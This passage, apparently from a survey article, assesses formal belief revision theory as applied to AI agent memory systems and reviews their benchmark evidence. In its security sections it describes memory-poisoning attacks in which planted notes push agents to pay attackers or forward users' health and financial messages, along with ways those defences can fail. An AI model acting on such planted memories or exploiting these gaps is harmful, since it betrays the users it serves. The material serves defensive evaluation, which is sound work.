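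| K∗7 Superexpansion | Revising by A and B together gives nothing beyond revising by A and then adding B | K ∗ (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B |
| K∗8 Subexpansion | If B fits with the result of revising by A, revising by both together gives at least as much | If ¬B ∉ K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A ∧ B) |

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A. To revise its beliefs K by A, a system first gives up ¬A and then adds A.

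A set that contains all its consequences is infinite, so no computer can store one. Sven Ove Hansson's version of the theory uses a belief base instead, a finite set H of explicitly stored claims. His postulates for contraction limit what may go. Under Core-Retainment, if contraction by A removes a claim b, then some set X ⊆ H must satisfy

A ∉ Cn(X) and A ∈ Cn(X ∪ {b}).

Contraction may remove b only if b helped to support A. Hansson's Relevance is stricter, since X must also include every belief that the contraction keeps.

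### One revision by hand

Let d be the claim that the dentist works at the Mill Road clinic, and n the claim that her number ends in 40. The base is H = {d, d → n}, where the arrow means "if … then", so H entails n. Then a recorded message states that her number does not end in 40, so the store must revise by ¬n.

By the Levi identity, contraction by n comes first. Neither claim entails n without the other, so the largest subsets of H that do not entail n are {d} and {d → n}. Adding ¬n gives three possible results, depending on what the store keeps:

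- {d, ¬n}: she still works at Mill Road, and the rule about its numbers is gone.
- {d → n, ¬n}: the rule stands, so it follows that she no longer works there.
- {¬n}: the store cautiously drops both old claims.

Each result is consistent, contains the new claim and has lost only claims that helped to entail n. The basic postulates don't determine which result to choose. That requires something more, such as an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how firmly to hold on to them. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives little guidance on where to get such a ranking. Revision is also co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time.

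Success requires the store to accept the new claim. If the recorded message belonged to a different dentist, n was true all along, and all three results contain a falsehood.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle had already built an algorithm for the same task. His truth maintenance system of 1979 records the reasons for each claim and labels the claim "in" if at least one of its reasons is valid, and "out" otherwise. A reason can require some claims to be in and others to be out, which allows defaults. For example, the rule d → n might hold by default as long as the claim "Mill Road has changed its numbers" is out.

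When ¬n arrives, n and ¬n are both in. The program follows the recorded reasons back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. If d is a premise, the default rule is the only assumption it can withdraw. The program brings "Mill Road has changed its numbers" in, and the rule goes out, along with n and anything that depended on n alone, such as a plan to text the dentist at that number. The program keeps the reasons, so a claim can come back in when its reasons become valid again.

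The system thus maintains the invariant that every claim labelled "in" is supported by a non-circular chain of valid reasons. The chains end in premises, which need no reasons, so a false premise stays "in" unless something contradicts it. Doyle used the more accurate name "reason maintenance" in a 1983 paper. According to Almeida and Casals, the early systems worked in practice but lacked a theory for judging them, which the AGM postulates later supplied.

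### How Kumiho maps revision onto a graph

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies that theory to Kumiho, an agent memory built on a graph database. The formal model is a tuple G = (I, R, E, τ). I is a set of items, such as "color-pref", and R is the set of their revisions, which are immutable snapshots. E is a set of typed links between revisions, such as Supersedes or Depends_On. Tags are movable pointers, such as "current", and the function τ maps each tag to a revision. The belief base is the combined content of all tagged revisions.

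| Operation | What happens in the graph |
|---|---|
| Revision by A | The system creates a revision with content A, links it to the old one with a Supersedes edge and moves the "current" tag to it |
| Expansion by A | The system creates a revision with the old content plus A and tags it, without removing other tags |
| Contraction by A | The system removes every tag that points to a revision containing A, or marks the item as deprecated so that searches skip it |

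Old revisions stay in the graph, so an operator can restore a belief by moving a tag back.

The definition of the base covers every tag, including historical ones. In one of Park's illustrations, an "initial" tag still points to a design decision that the agent has since replaced. Read literally, the definition counts that old decision as a current belief.

In Park's example, a user likes warm tones, and the agent has chosen an earth-tone palette that depends on this preference. The user then switches to cool tones. The tag moves to a new revision, and "warm tones" leaves the base. A search along the dependency edges flags that the palette may need review, but the agent decides whether to change it. Until the agent changes it, the base contains both a preference for cool tones and an earth-tone palette.

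That base counts as consistent because the logic behind the proofs treats each belief as an independent proposition, regardless of what its text means. Each belief is a ground triple, a concrete statement with an item, a field and a text value, such as ⟨color-pref, summary, "cool tones"⟩. No triple entails or contradicts another, so a store that held both "warm tones" and "cool tones" as the color-pref summary would also be consistent.

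Park deliberately chose such a weak logic. Giorgos Flouris and colleagues showed in 2005 that description logics, the richer languages behind many web ontologies, do not in general support the AGM postulates, although classical propositional logic does. The tradeoff is that Kumiho's logic cannot express general rules such as "at most one active preference per topic". The logic is used only in the proofs, and the running system does not evaluate logical formulas.

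### What the Kumiho proofs establish

Park claims to prove versions of K∗2 to K∗6 for belief bases, along with Relevance and Core-Retainment. Success follows directly from the definition of revision, and so does Inclusion if the new revision contains only A. Extensionality is nearly trivial for single triples, because two triples are equivalent only when they are identical. The proof does not cover how beliefs are translated into triples, so it does not guarantee that an agent will write the same belief as the same triple each time.

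Vacuity is harder to reconcile with the colour example. The proof of Consistency relies on different triples never contradicting each other. By that standard, "cool tones" doesn't conflict with "warm tones", so Vacuity requires the old preference to stay, but revision removes it. In a live example, a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, and Park explains that Vacuity does not apply because the two claims contradict each other. The two arguments use different notions of contradiction. A background rule that each item has only one current summary would probably fix this, and propositional logic can express that rule for any fixed list of values. Consistency would then rule out some combinations of beliefs, and its proof would have to show that revision removes every real conflict.

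The proof of Core-Retainment also has a gap. Suppose one revision contains the beliefs that the user likes cool tones and that she is allergic to latex. Contracting by the first belief removes the tag from the whole revision, so the allergy belief leaves the base too. Core-Retainment permits this only if the allergy belief helped to support the colour preference, which is impossible between independent triples. Park concedes in the proof that restoring the removed belief does not entail the contracted one, and appeals instead to the fact that both were in the same revision, but the postulate requires logical support. The argument for Relevance has the same gap. Park states Relevance without Hansson's extra clause, which makes it the same condition as Core-Retainment.

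Both postulates hold if every revision contains exactly one belief. Kumiho offers this as an option, but by default a revision can contain several beliefs, and whoever updates one of them must copy the others into the new revision.

The same distinction matters for Recovery, an AGM postulate about contraction that Park rejects:

K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A.

Recovery requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. In Park's counterexample, one revision contains A, B and C. Contraction by A removes all three from the base, and adding A back restores only A. Park defends this result on the grounds that restoring old beliefs in an archive should be a deliberate step that appears in the history. That is a reasonable design, and Recovery is the most disputed of the AGM postulates. However, Core-Retainment also fails in this counterexample. With one belief per revision,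 contraction by tag removal removes only A, and adding A back restores the base, so Core-Retainment and Recovery both hold. Under Park's definitions, then, neither arrangement satisfies Core-Retainment while violating Recovery, which is the combination the paper claims.

K∗7 and K∗8 remain open. They require a system's choices to fit together across different inputs, and a classic theorem shows that a revision operator satisfies all eight postulates only if a single ranking could produce its choices. Park gives arguments for both but does not count them as proved, because Kumiho has no such ranking. A ranking could use how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, or a confidence score from a language model, but none of these suits every case. For example, the latest statement should settle a colour preference, whereas a claim about which port a server uses should depend on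 evidence.

The theorems also don't cover how the search ranks results. In the live example, a search for "favorite color" returned blue with a score of 4.70 and black with 3.27. Under the formal model, blue should not have appeared, because it had lost its tag and the model excludes untagged revisions from search. The filter Park describes checks whether an item is deprecated, not whether a revision has a tag, which would explain the result. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's compliance scenarios despite this gap between the formal model and the implementation. The agent is prompted to prefer the newer memory, so the answer depends on a language model following that instruction.

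*Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) separates the requirement that the store hold the currently valid state from the requirement that only the right records influence an answer. A correct answer is weak evidence that either is met, because an agent can answer correctly from the recent conversation while an obsolete memory remains active.

### Correctness conditions for the whole store

Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, a proposal from May, defines correctness over the whole sequence of states that a memory passes through. In this design, Governed Evolving Memory, each state consists of stored content, links between pieces of content, and policies that restrict how the state may change. The operators are ingestion, revision, forgetting and retrieval. Six conditions apply:

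- **C1.** A query returns the most recent unarchived value as current, and older values only on request.
- **C2.** Every change respects the policies, and no revision lets a superseded value come back as current.
- **C3.** A change to one unit triggers a check of the units that depend on it.
- **C4.** Revision and forgetting preserve the provenance of every unit that remains reachable.
- **C5.** Active memory stays within a set size, and archived content remains recoverable.
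- **C6.** Each retrieval updates a unit's salience, a measure of importance, so that frequent use protects it from fading.

An agent that answered "blue" after the colour search would break C1. C3 would make the check of the earth-tone palette automatic, but it does not require the result to be correct.

A prototype called MemState checks each change against the policies before committing it and rejects any change that violates them. If a project deadline moves from 15 March to 20 April, MemState adds the new date to the history of the deadline field and by default returns only the latest entry. Orogat states that C1, C2 and C4 hold by construction. But a language model chooses the topic and field for each new value. If it files the April date under a different topic, each date is the latest entry in its own history, and a query can still return 15 March as current.

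Orogat also argues that ordinary databases, which create, read, update and delete individual records, cannot meet the six conditions, but calls these arguments "structural claims, not theorems". No existing benchmark contains the correct answers needed to measure C2, C3 and C5 together. For now, the conditions are best read as a specification, and they share a weakness with the Success postulate. If someone mistypes the new deadline, C1 requires the store to return the wrong date, and under C6, every query about the deadline makes that date less likely to fade.

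### Consistency, provenance and truth

A set of claims is consistent if they could all be true together, even if some or all are false. For example, ten independent triples can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and storing all ten is consistent whichever combination is the actual one.

Provenance, a record of where a claim came from, is a different property. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) prove that, under assumptions about an agent's memory store and its intake checks, every accepted claim has a finite trail that ends in recognised sources or in explicit markers for missing ones. The proof is another induction. It works because each new claim records what it depends on, and those earlier claims already have trails.

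The trails help detect false corroboration. He and Yu count two claims as independent only if their trails end in separate sets of sources. This would reveal that two supplier registers copy from the same directory, if the graph records the copying. He and Yu do not present any of this as a test of truth. Lack of support does not make a claim false, and a claim can be in the store, have an authentic signature and satisfy every rule of evidence and still be false.

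To get from provenance to truth takes one more premise:

1. The record shows that source S asserted A at time t.
2. What S asserted was true at time t and is still true.
3. Therefore A.

Traceability establishes line 1. Line 2 is about the dentist, the clinic or the bank, and no postulate or signature can establish it.

Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, claims to have designed agents that "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". The design records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of knowledge on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes detectable. An agent may output only what can be reached by following links back from a recorded piece. Wright concludes that this rule "eliminates hallucination by fiat".

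The claim is true by definition if hallucination means output with no basis in the record and something enforces the rule. To enforce it on an agent that uses ordinary language, a program would first have to decide whether each sentence belongs to the closure. The claim fails if hallucination also includes confident false statements, because a wrong account number is fingerprinted and stored permanently in the ledger like any other entry. The rule also permits outdated facts. An update adds a new piece with a link from the old one, so the closure of a new phone number contains the old number, and the agent may give out either.

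Park similarly claims that Kumiho's graph contains no fabricated information, so there is "nothing for the model to hallucinate from". None of the postulates supports the claim that the graph is free of fabrication. The Success postulate admits any claim that arrives, and the claims come from summaries written by a language model. Kumiho also has a language model invent three to five hypothetical future scenarios when it processes a conversation, and it indexes them beside the summary to help later searches.

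The second half does not follow from the first, because a language model can also invent things from what it learned in training. He and Yu make this point about agents with a flawless store, and Park's own error analysis illustrates it. In 21 of the 27 wrong answers in one evaluation, the search found the right memory, but the language model writing the answer ignored it or made up details around it. One such answer included the fact that a speaker had quit sugar but added a made-up recipe for dairy-free ice cream.

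Park and Wright's best reply is that they mean something narrower than truth. On this reading, a fabrication is a statement that no source ever made, and a traceable store makes such statements detectable. When an answer turns out to be wrong, someone can trace it to the faulty entry, correct that entry and find everything that depends on it. This is an advantage over a language model's weights, where nobody can point to the entry behind a mistake. Consistency also helps, since a contradiction proves that at least one stored claim is false. Kumiho gets little of that benefit because its triples never contradict each other.

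The narrower claim still needs a check between the store and the answer. He and Yu propose a gate that compares each statement about the agent, its user and their relationships with the supported claims before release. With such a gate, an accurate version of the claim would be that the answers the gate covers are true if every source is right and up to date, each derivation is sound and the gate passes only what the store supports. People can estimate how often the condition on sources fails by checking a sample of stored claims against the world.

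## Benchmark results for memory systems that carry proofs

A test can show that a program departs from its formal model or that an assumption fails in practice, but it cannot refute a correct theorem about the model. It can also measure things the theorem does not cover, such as whether the agent's answers are right. Published results for these memory systems mix these kinds of evidence, often in a single table. Security tests mostly report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that made the system take the attacker's action. How much a rate of zero shows depends on which parts of the system could have failed during the test.

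### TMA-NM with correct labels

Louck designed both TMA-NM and its benchmark. The scenarios come from twelve fields, such as payroll and healthcare. Each attack uses a planted memory meant to make the agent pay someone, buy something, change a setting or send out data. Four of the five studies below used the same eight language models from six vendors. The fifth put TMA-NM on top of Mem0, a memory framework for production agents, and used six models.

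| Study | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with TMA-NM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack and three kinds of laundering | 84% direct, 68% laundered | 0 of 192 for each | 0–2.0% |
| Wider study with blatant, disguised and informed attacks | 31.2% | 0 of 4,032 | 0–0.1% |
| Four published attacks, rebuilt by Louck | 38.2% | 0 of 1,152 | 0–0.3% |
| Agent that works over several turns | 61.7% | 0 of 128 | 0–2.9% |
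| TMA-NM over Mem0 | 50.0% | 0 of 96 | 0–3.8% |

(Louck gives three of these intervals. Those for the rebuilt attacks and the multi-turn agent follow from the counts by the same formula.)

The main study (the first row of the table) assumes, as the theorem does, that the monitor's origin labels are correct. The gate is a short deterministic rule that runs in 1.3 microseconds and calls no language model. The attackers in these studies had neither the independent backers nor the user authorisation needed to get an untrusted payee past the gate, so with correct labels, any program that follows the rule must score zero. The trials therefore test whether the implementation follows the rule, and it passed.

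The effective sample is also smaller than 4,032, because the gate has something to stop only when the language model proposes the attacker's action. In the wider study, the undefended agent did so in 31.2% of runs, which suggests that about 1,260 of the 4,032 actually tested the gate. The interval of 0 to 0.1% is not a limit on the failure probability in use, because Louck chose the attacks and the set-up excluded mislabelling, the most obvious way for the system to fail.

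Two of the studies come closer to testing an assumption. The wider study traced values by text matching, but its informed attackers, who knew how TMA-NM worked, did not try to evade the matching. They added forged notes such as "Bank-confirmed" to the planted text, which had no effect because TMA-NM's rule ignores wording. The Mem0 run tested whether labels survive in a store that rewrites its contents. They did, because the monitor keeps its own record of where each item came from. In that run, TMA-NM also allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as the undefended agent.

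Louck then removed the mechanisms one at a time. Without origin labels, attack success returned to the undefended level. This agrees with theorem T2 but was expected, since the labels are the only part of the design that blocks attacks. Without the rule that lets trusted parties vouch for a value, attack success stayed at zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither figure.

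TMA-NM's usefulness depends heavily on how often legitimate actions can satisfy the vouching rule. In the main study, it allowed every legitimate action that had two independent backers and asked the user to confirm the rest. Louck did not measure how often real payments have two independent backers, so the number of confirmations a user would face is unknown.

One rival rule assumes that stored memory is clean, so it blocks nothing here and gets the same scores as no defence, 84% and 68%. Louck based the rule on two published systems, CaMeL and Fides. *PerMIT* objects that the rule's failure does not show that every deployment of those systems would fail. Louck's test of a language model as a judge of suspicious memories is more informative, because its outcome did not follow from the set-up. The test used 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions. A threshold that allowed every legitimate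 action let through 25.9% of the attacks, while one strict enough to let through only 3.7% of the attacks allowed just a third of the legitimate actions.

TMA-NM does not block answer bias, in which an untrusted memory changes what the agent tells the user without causing an action. A planted note could still lead the agent to recommend a bad supplier. Louck says that this bias remained high under every defence, including TMA-NM. The theorem does not cover answer bias, so this result does not contradict it, but a user who follows the recommendation may make the harmful payment herself.

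### When trust is misplaced

Louck also tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the parties that vouch for a value. With a threshold of two, the attack never succeeded with one compromised party but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Raising the threshold to three brought the success rate back to zero. When the two compromised parties belonged to the same administrative domain, a monitor that simply counted parties failed 67% of the time, while one that checked their domains did not fail. This experiment does test an assumption of the theorem, and the system failed in cases where the theorem does not rule out failure.

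Wrong labels had an even larger effect in another design. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new observation has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If there are n possible values, the update rule gives the observation a likelihood of r if its value is the true one and (1 − r)/(n − 1) if one of the others is. One observation of a false value therefore multiplies its odds against the true value by

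r(n − 1)/(1 − r).

Singh simulated an attacker who contradicts four trusted observations by repeating a false claim through a channel with reliability 0.2. In 400 trials per setting, even 50 repetitions never changed the belief, because with two possible values the formula's multiplier is 0.25, so each repetition makes the false claim less likely. A memory that kept only the latest value adopted the false claim every time.

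Singh reports that the defence holds for any number of repetitions at reliabilities up to 0.5, but under the published update rule that limit is correct only when there are two possible values. For n values, the break-even point is 1/n. With ten values and a reliability of 0.2, each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of the false value by 2.25. If all values start out equally likely, 22 repetitions are enough to overturn four trusted observations with a reliability of 0.9 each. Nous adds each new value it receives to the list, so an attacker could lower the break-even point by first planting a few other false values.

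In these simulations an oracle assigned the reliability of each channel, much as the TMA-NM tests took the monitor's labels as correct. Singh then routed the same false claim through a trusted tool. When the claim inherited the tool's reliability, attack success rose from 0% to 100%. Tracing the claim back to its untrusted origin returned the rate to 0%, but Nous does not implement such tracing. The update arithmetic was the same in all three cases, so the difference in attack success came from the reliability label.

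Caution about sources can also reduce accuracy when the distrusted source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with reliability 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%.

### PerMIT with different decision-makers at the gate

*PerMIT*'s security tests use Trojan Hippo, a benchmark from another research group. The attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, which the agent stores in memory. When the user mentions a sensitive topic in a later session, such as her health or finances, the instruction directs the agent to forward her message to the attacker. *PerMIT*'s harness puts the attacker's text in the agent's memory, correctly labeled "untrusted", and runs the agent. A separate probe then requests an address from the reader and passes the result to the email tool, so the test does not depend on the agent starting the attack.

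The table gives utility first and attack success second, both in percent. Utility is the harmonic mean of seven ability scores, so it is zero if any of those scores is zero.

| Who decides at the gate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every request is accepted | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| A simulated user who is always right | 96 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
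| The same language model, as its own verifier | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters | 80 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 67 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters | 77 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

The 10% in the first row is consistent with Action Integrity, because the theorem assumes that approvals are sound, and a gate that accepts everything violates that assumption. The row measures how often an attack works when the assumption fails, which the theorem does not cover. The figure is low partly because the reader may refuse to pass the attack on or may return clean text.

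This also weakens the evidence about the verifiers. If attacks rarely succeed when every request is accepted, the verifiers had few harmful requests to catch. *PerMIT* acknowledges that not every case put harmful text in front of them. The zeros for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not evidence that the verifiers work, since attacks on it also failed with no defence, whatever kind of memory it used. Kimi K2.5 is the better test, because attacks on it succeeded 80% of the time with no defence and two common kinds of memory.

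*PerMIT* reports a sample size for only one of the rival defences, which was tested on twenty cases per configuration. If its own configurations also had twenty cases each, as rates in steps of 5% suggest, then zero successful attacks in one configuration gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the true success rate. Tests on three further language models also found no successful attacks under any verifier. But these tests may have reused the same attacks, so adding up the trials could overstate the evidence.

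The loss in utility is clearer. On harmless tasks, language models that checked their own requests wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of them, while the two small Qwen verifiers wrongly rejected 5% to 34%. The larger Qwen verifier was not reliably better. With Kimi K2.5, it reduced utility to 50, compared with 90 when all decisions were correct. *PerMIT* did not measure how much time human reviewers would need.

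The experiments also did not test an attacker who keeps rewriting a payload until a live verifier accepts it, which is the obvious strategy against a gate that depends on a language model's judgement. *PerMIT* leaves for future work an attack in which harmless-looking pieces are approved separately and combined later. Action Integrity allows this attack because each piece was approved.

### A provable policy that failed in code

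The same tests included a rival defence that *Trojan Hippo* calls the provable policy. It marks a session as untrusted once the agent has read outside content, then blocks all outgoing messages from that session. *Trojan Hippo* reported no successful attacks against it. When the *PerMIT* team ran the supplied code with GLM-5, two of twenty attacks succeeded with each of two memory types. The 95% interval for the attack success rate with each memory type is roughly 3% to 30%.

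The team traced the failures to the email search tool. After a search, the tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but the part that guards outgoing email kept a separate record that still listed the session as trusted. All four logs show this mismatch, but they do not show that a stored memory triggered the emails, so the figure may not measure memory poisoning itself.

This is an implementation gap, like the outdated label in the bill-paying store. The policy itself would have stopped the emails. Somebody discovered the failures by running the code with another language model, and a proof about the policy would have been equally true before and after that run.

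### Shared memories and held-out tasks

*PerMIT* also lets agents share memories. An entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once 10 reviewers have endorsed it. If a reviewer rejects it, a panel of up to 31 decides, and the entry passes with 20 acceptances. *PerMIT* derives a bound on the chance that a harmful entry passes. Suppose attackers control two reviewers and each honest reviewer catches a harmful entry 60% of the time. The other eight endorsers must all miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel route adds about 0.83%, for a total of 0.90% per attempt.

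Across five billion simulated attempts, some of which used adaptive strategies, the measured risk stayed below the bound. The simulation drew reviewers' decisions at random using the assumed rates, so it tests the derivation and the protocol but not whether real reviewers catch 60% of harmful entries. *PerMIT* also found that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model might.

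In a much smaller live test, the team submitted twelve harmful payloads to communities of agents that were building a shared knowledge base for telephone support. None became available to everyone, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the payloads' success rate at about 22%. The count excludes harm from entries that an agent accepted personally before promotion. An entry may also fail because too few reviewers remain. The agents work in sequence, so in a community of twelve only the first few contributors could ever collect ten endorsements.

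The shared knowledge helped on tasks the agents had not seen. Across 24 such tasks, with two trials each and four community sizes, the average score rose by 0.136 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.209) and by 0.112 for Kimi K2.5 (0.034 to 0.198). GLM-5 gained 0.005, with an interval that includes zero, but it already scored 0.96 without the shared knowledge. A repeat in banking produced no detectable gain for any of the three models, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed.

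These gains are evidence for sharing knowledge and do not depend on the theorems. In the largest communities, agents given unfiltered entries scored higher than agents given entries that had passed the endorsement filter in all three cases, for example 0.88 against 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two sets of entries differed in content and length. Still, any reason to use the filter has to come from the attacks it stops, and the evidence on that comes from the tests with the twelve payloads.

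### Kumiho's compliance suite and recall scores

Kumiho has a proof-related test as well as ordinary benchmarks. In this test, it passed 49 compliance scenarios, all written by Park. Each scenario creates beliefs in a fresh graph, revises or contracts them, and checks the result. Some are deliberately awkward, with ten revisions in quick succession or items named "color" and "colour".

The scenarios compare the program with its specification only in cases Park thought of. They missed the Core-Retainment failure, in which a contraction also removes an unrelated belief from the same revision. Either no scenario contained such a revision or the check did not count the lost belief as an error. The 49 passes also do not put a limit on the failure probability, because the scenarios were not drawn from an operational profile.

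LoCoMo, the most common benchmark for agent memory, tests whether a system can answer questions about what the speakers said in ten long conversations, each spread over at least 19 sessions. The usual score is token-level F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the answer key. Kumiho scored 0.447 on 1,540 questions. It also declined to answer 97.5% of a separate set of 446 questions whose answers were not in the conversation, though a program that declined every question would score 100% on that set.

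Park calls 0.447 the highest reported score on this metric, but the comparison table also lists a rival, Memobase, with scores for each type of question and no overall score. Weighted by the same numbers of questions, Memobase's scores average 0.461. The two systems ran under different conditions, so these results do not reliably show which is better. The overall score also has little to do with the postulates because, as Park points out, LoCoMo's questions do not require a system to notice a contradiction or replace an old belief.

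LoCoMo-Plus is harder because the question shares few words with the memory it depends on. For example, a speaker who gave up sugar months ago mentions trying new desserts. A language model judged Kumiho correct on 374 of 401 such cases, or 93.3%. The best published result for another system was 45.7%. Park reports that the benchmark's developers then ran Kumiho themselves and got a score in the mid-80s, which is still a wide lead. A score of 85% would mean about 60 errors instead of 27, so the error rate more than doubled in their run.

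In the abstract, Park attributes the shortfall "entirely" to the language model that writes the answers, but Park's failure analysis attributes only 21 of the 27 errors (78%) to that model. The other six (22%) are failures of the memory system. Its search found no relevant memory, so a better language model would not fix them.

An earlier run on 200 cases scored 61.6%. Between the two runs, Park added imagined future situations in which a memory might matter, extracted events with their consequences, and filtered the search results. The postulates cover none of these additions, so the gain in accuracy came from outside the proved part of the system. Language models helped write the LoCoMo-Plus cases, and Park warns that the cases may favour a system whose own language model generates similar links.

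### When a belief update changes the answer

A memory system can score well on LoCoMo even when its method of revising beliefs makes little difference to the score. Singh showed this by replacing the Bayesian update in Nous with a rule that keeps the latest value. On 385 questions from three conversations, token-level F1 fell from 36.8% to 36.3%, while the score from a language-model judge rose from 69.6% to 72.5%. Removing the feature that lists every value ever recorded did more harm, lowering the judge's score to 66.6%, mostly because of questions that ask for a list.

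Singh attributes this to the LoCoMo data, in which most facts appear once or change cleanly, so the latest value is usually right. To test this, Singh wrote 60 scenarios with contradictory statements, in which speakers sounded confident to varying degrees. Nous estimated each statement's reliability from its wording. In one group of scenarios, the confident statements were false and the hesitant ones true, and Nous got every answer wrong. In the rest, it answered every question correctly, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements.

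That contrast is the most useful part of the experiment, because Singh built the link between confidence and truth into the other four groups. The result shows that the update works when the reliabilities are informative. Whether a speaker's confidence is informative in real conversations is an empirical question that Singh leaves for later work. Confidence is also easy to exploit, since false claims in an authoritative style received an average reliability of 0.96.

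Nous also guarantees mathematically that a belief becomes less certain if nothing refreshes it. This holds because the update mixes the belief with a uniform distribution, and such a mixture is always at least as uncertain as the original. The inequality Singh gives is too weak to prove this, since it only keeps uncertainty above a shrinking fraction of its old value. LoCoMo never triggered this fading, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it helps.

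### Faults in the answer keys and the scoring

Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is right. If the answer key is "her favourite colour is black", the wrong answer "her favourite colour is blue" scores 0.8, while the correct answer "black" scores 0.33. Many developers therefore use a language model as a judge, which brings other problems. The same Nous answers averaged 32.5% by word overlap and 60.0% by a lenient judge. On questions that needed general knowledge, the judge marked 62.5% of answers correct, although the retrieved text contained less than half of the words in the key.

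Singh also cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found that a judge used for LoCoMo accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The audit also found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key, or roughly 99 of 1,540 questions, so a perfect memory would score about 93.6% with a strict judge. EverMemOS's developers report a score of 93.05%, but Park notes that nobody had independently reproduced it. A score this close to that limit could come from a nearly perfect memory or from a judge that accepts wrong answers.

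## Errors in translating language into logic

Most of the rules that people want an AI system to follow exist only as prose, such as a refund policy, a statute or a page of instructions to an agent. Solvers and proof assistants cannot process prose. In the usual design, a language model therefore translates the text into logic, a step known as autoformalisation, and a solver or proof assistant checks the result:

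1. A language model turns a document into a set of formal rules, M, over a fixed list of variables.
2. A language model translates a question and a proposed answer into premises P and a conclusion C, using the same variables.
3. The solver decides whether C follows from M and P together.

Researchers have applied versions of this design to several kinds of text. *ATA* (2025) formalises terms and conditions once and checks individual claims against them. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a language model's reasoning into logic. If the vocabulary has no variable for something in a step, a language model adds one, and the program stops trying to translate the step after three such attempts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions into access rules that ordinary software enforces while the agent runs.

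The solver is most useful where rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give the example of a park with a low-season price, a senior discount and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she cannot afford to enter. Two Claude models accepted that answer, but the solver found that she can enter if she buys $15 of credits for $9, which brings the total with tax to $35.34. However, the solver relies on formal rules translated by a language model, and *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) points out that the correctness of the whole system depends on that translation.

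### A refund rule with the wrong start date

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery and not later. The language model that formalises the policy writes

refundDue ↔ requestDay − purchaseDay ≤ 30,

although the policy counts from deliveryDay. A customer buys a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 20 March and asks for a refund on 10 April. The shop's chatbot tells her that she is too late. To check this answer, the language model translates her case correctly: purchaseDay = 0, deliveryDay = 19, requestDay = 40, with the conclusion "not refundDue". Since 40 is more than 30, the solver proves the conclusion and approves the answer. Only 21 days have passed since delivery, so the policy forbids the refusal that the solver has just proved correct.

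This is a requirement gap between the policy, which expresses what the shop wants, and the formula, which is the specification. If the language model had misread the customer's dates, the error would belong to the model gap, because the premises would misdescribe the world. The solver is sound, but that does not protect the customer here, just as it did not when Hollis Plumbing's insurance had lapsed.

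The wrong date matters more often when delivery is slower. If every parcel arrives the day after purchase, the two rules disagree only about requests made on day 31. A shop that used the wrong date and took eight weeks to deliver its sofas would refuse every refund.

### What the 99% figure measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this design as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock Guardrails service for screening language model output. The launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

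An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report a test of the feature. Their main measure is

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

An approval is a verdict of "Valid", meaning the solver proved the answer from the formal rules. Soundness here is a measured rate, unlike the logical property of the same name. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) also report soundness above 99% in the earlier version of the paper, which has the same title.

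The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs from an extended version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. The team made most of the other 186 mechanically, by deleting a condition from a correct answer, negating its claim or merging contradictory answers. Each pair was run three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The rules were generated automatically, and nobody corrected them before the test.

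The table compares the feature with three alternatives: LINC, an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic; a panel of three language-model judges that must agree; and SelfCheckGPT, which checks repeated responses for consistency.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
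| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Panel of language-model judges | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
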